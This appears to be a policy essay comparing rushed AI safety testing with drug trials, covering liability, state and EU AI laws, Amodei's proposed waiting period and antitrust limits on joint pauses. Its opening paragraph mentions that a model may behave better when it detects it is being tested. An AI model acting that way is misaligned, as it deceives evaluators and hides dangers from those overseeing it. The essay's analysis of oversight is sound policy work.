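Volunteers in a drug trial take the same drug as later patients, though they may be healthier. AI testers have to guess what millions of users will try, and a model may behave better if it detects that it is being tested. Askell and colleagues argued in 2019 that even well-informed companies could underestimate the danger, because neural networks are hard to interpret and nobody can check every possible input. METR's doubts about Anthropic's latest risk report suggest that much of this problem remains.

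If AI safety tests are poor at finding dangers, cutting them may reduce safety less than a similar cut in a drug trial, because skipping a test that would have found nothing does no harm. But managers can also defend the cut more easily when nobody knows what the test was worth. Poor tests will also let dangerous models through even without a race, so a harmful release would be only weak evidence that rivalry was to blame.

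Mistakes from a hurried test should be easier to correct in AI than in drugs when the developer runs the model on its own computers. After release, such a developer can add a filter or withdraw the model within hours, whereas Merck withdrew Vioxx more than four years after its own trial had revealed the danger. But someone has to trace the harm to the model first, which may be difficult with fraud or disinformation because nothing like a prescription record connects the victim to the product.

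Models with downloadable weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, are much harder to correct. Anyone who has a copy can keep it and train it to ignore its safeguards, so testing before release matters more for these models than for almost any drug. Askell and colleagues warn that withdrawing even a hosted model comes too late if the harm is irreversible.

### Who pays for the harm

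Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI at the time, argue that markets, liability law and regulation give companies reason to make safe products. Customers pay less for a product they know to be dangerous. When they can't judge the danger, courts and regulators can make carelessness expensive. Drug companies face all three pressures. Sales fall after new safety warnings, Merck paid billions to settle lawsuits, and the FDA can reject an application.

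AI companies feel some market pressure too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says he asks new staff to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He reports that rivals then become much more interested in those practices. This pressure may work well for published policies, but job candidates are unlikely to know that a company has cancelled a safety test.

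Customers also have less reason to demand safety when other people bear the risk. Askell and colleagues point out that faulty car brakes can injure pedestrians as well as drivers. Kolt (2024) argues that AI companies do not bear the costs of diffuse harm to society, so they have limited incentive to install adequate safeguards. A drug usually harms the people who take it, so this difference should make racing more damaging in AI than in drug development.

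Lawsuits can correct part of the problem, but a company can't pay more than it has. An article in Lawfare calls this AI's judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company worth $100 billion faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $100 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that to remove the danger.

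Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes punitive damages when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. If the same fault causes 1,000 small accidents for every catastrophe, the company in the example would expect one small accident. An extra $10 billion in damages for that accident would make the company pay for the full risk. But courts would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, and the penalty would not apply to faults that cause no small accidents first.

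A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would have frontier companies share liability, which would give each company a reason to care about its rivals' testing. Another Lawfare article argues that lawsuits can supplement regulation, but that regulation is preferable if only one is possible. That seems right for catastrophes, since a court can award damages only after the harm has happened.

### Two readings of the drug evidence

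Drug companies also gain from launching early, so Askell and colleagues ask why these companies do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and markets have together raised the minimum level of safety to an acceptable one, but they offer no data for this. In a footnote, they acknowledge that trying to build a large lead may be a poor strategy, or that some unidentified factor may restrain drug companies and would restrain AI companies too.

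The drug evidence supports some optimism. Kao found only small changes in trial design after a rival's approval, and the rotavirus vaccine race produced unusually large safety trials. No study has shown that drugs from close races harm more patients than similar drugs that had a long lead over their rivals. Someone could reasonably conclude that companies care enough about lawsuits and their reputations to keep testing properly, and that fears about AI races are exaggerated.

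Alternatively, the damage may have been small because the FDA prevented the worst shortcuts. If so, the drug record is a poor guide to what AI companies will do without a similar regulator.

Some findings favour this second reading. After a rival's approval, Kao's four measures of trial design fell by only 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations, after conversion to that unit. The share of trials with results posted within two years fell about twice as much, by 0.11 standard deviations. The FDA examines the design of pivotal trials closely but for years barely enforced the duty to post results. In structural biology, where no regulator has to approve the work, Hill and Stein attributed a fall in quality of 0.4 standard deviations to competition.

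These figures fit the idea that rivalry does more damage where no authority checks the work, but they don't prove it. Hill and Stein compared projects of high and low potential, which is probably a larger contrast than one rival's approval. Companies may also have cut reporting more than design because secrecy helps them against a rival, whether or not anyone enforces the rules.

The more optimistic reading has gaps too. Kao did not measure whether rivalry makes trials shorter or smaller, which could matter more than blinding for detecting rare harms. And so few drugs leave the market for safety reasons that researchers could easily miss a doubling of the risk.

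A better test would compare drug races under strict and weak rules. Before 1962, for example, US companies did not have to prove that a new drug worked. Researchers could examine whether companies in close races weakened their trials more before that requirement than after it, although medicine and record-keeping also changed a great deal over that time.

### Laws that require testing or disclosure

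Several AI laws could serve as a minimum evidence standard, but only the European Union's directly requires developers to test. None requires a regulator's approval before release.

| Law | Is testing required? | What developers must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Only as the developer's own safety framework provides | The framework, summaries of risk assessments, and serious incidents within 15 days |
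| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The framework, and serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | The same, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Similar to California |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Documentation and serious incidents, to regulators |

California's law makes some shortcuts riskier by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A developer that drops a promised test may break the law. But developers write these frameworks themselves and can change them later if they publish their reasons, so a company under pressure from a rival can lower the standard it has to meet.

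Penalties are also modest. The news site The Paypers reports that New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of a covered developer's annual revenue. Enforcement could also be weak, as it has been for the FDA's requirement to post trial results.

Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits, which the law firm Morrison Foerster says is a first for a US state. An auditor could discover that a developer had skipped tests it promised to run. But an annual audit may come after several of that year's models are already on sale.

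The EU law comes closest to a minimum standard. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites the law's requirements that developers evaluate models and reduce their risks as a way to raise safety practices across the industry. The evaluations must include red-teaming. The European Commission can fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order them to withdraw a model. But a developer can start selling a model before any official has judged whether the tests were good enough.

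At the federal level, the United States relies on the voluntary White House accord. It covers audits, internal controls and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). President Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

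### Doubts about an FDA for AI

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, who led the studies of FDA deadlines, and Carson Ezell warn that simply copying the FDA's approach would suit AI badly. A drug is a fixed compound, but developers update AI models and other companies build on them, so it is hard to define which product a regulator would approve. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to some of the harms from AI, and the harms may spread beyond the original user. Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval altogether, but suggest developing it gradually through experiments and lessons from other industries.

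Regulators also need to understand the technology. Askell and colleagues worry that companies could move to countries with weaker rules. Moving would not help a company much if the rules applied to sales, just as a Swiss drug company still needs FDA approval to sell in the United States. It would help more if the rules applied to training or to a model's use inside the company.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes registering frontier models and creating regulatory markets, in which private regulators compete for developers' business under government oversight. Registration would let the government know which models exist, but it would not test them. Private regulators might adapt faster than a government agency, but because they would compete for developers, the government would have to punish lenient ones to avoid another race to the bottom.

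### A wait before a model helps build the next one

On 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined a possible US law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators inside the companies. A developer would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei would let the government block training or releases. That power would make the plan much more like drug regulation than the state laws are.

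A developer that has to wait 60 days gains little by finishing its checks for research use in ten, though the wait doesn't ensure that anyone uses the time well. Sixty days is longer than the two to four weeks that outside evaluators have reported for several recent models. But the wait would not apply to public sales, so a developer could still rush its pre-launch tests.

US drug law had a similar rule from 1938 to 1962. A company could generally sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more evidence, and each request restarted the 60 days. By late 1961, European doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in 1962. The waiting period protected Americans mainly because Kelsey could extend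 it, so an AI waiting period would probably work better if a regulator could do the same.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day waiting period. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe was still 47 percent under a rule that allowed up to 12 months of delay, so four months would presumably help less.

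Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and argues that companies should stop rather than slow down slightly. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

OpenAI's leaders made a different proposal the same day. According to VandeHei and Allen, they want shared limits on how far AI can surpass humans, and they want companies to prove their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. This is more like a drug application than a fixed wait is, because the developer has to produce evidence. Someone would still need the authority to reject that evidence.

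David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs, while startups and the makers of small custom models cannot. This is a real concern, since an expensive minimum standard can also deter small drug companies. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, as New York did with its revenue threshold. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those people can download and customise, so an exemption would leave some of the models they worry about uncovered.

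*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks had also argued in September that companies do not need the government's permission to slow down. That is true of a company acting alone. Lotz reports, for example, that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But in Gan's model, restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule for all labs.

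### Antitrust and joint pauses

A drug company doesn't need its rivals' agreement to run a proper trial, because the FDA demands similar evidence from all of them. AI companies have no common rule, and agreeing on one among themselves could violate US antitrust law. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering its benefits. For most other agreements, they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead applies these principles to several ways developers might pause after a model fails a safety test.

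| Type of pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides independently | Low |
| Developers sign an agreement to pause | Considerable, because it could count as an illegal limit on output |
| Developers promise a shared auditor that they will pause if any developer's model fails | Uncertain, though a court might weigh the benefits |
| A law requires the pause | None |

A current lawsuit concerns public statements, which are less formal than any of these agreements. The Associated Press reports that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another.

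According to Felstead's analysis, the subscribers will probably need more than similar statements, because the law requires an agreement and courts have refused to treat parallel behaviour alone as one. But even a weak lawsuit can make companies more reluctant to cooperate. Before the suit, Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

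In November, most of the antitrust experts questioned by the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, since companies could use a broad exemption to protect their profits. Clear guidance might be enough for joint testing, but it would not remove the risk from an agreement to limit output, so a law that imposes the pause is safer than such an agreement.

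Companies can also test one another's models without agreeing to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025, but only with models that were already public, a limitation Felstead notes. Testing unreleased models could catch problems earlier, but it would also give each company advance notice of its rival's next launch.
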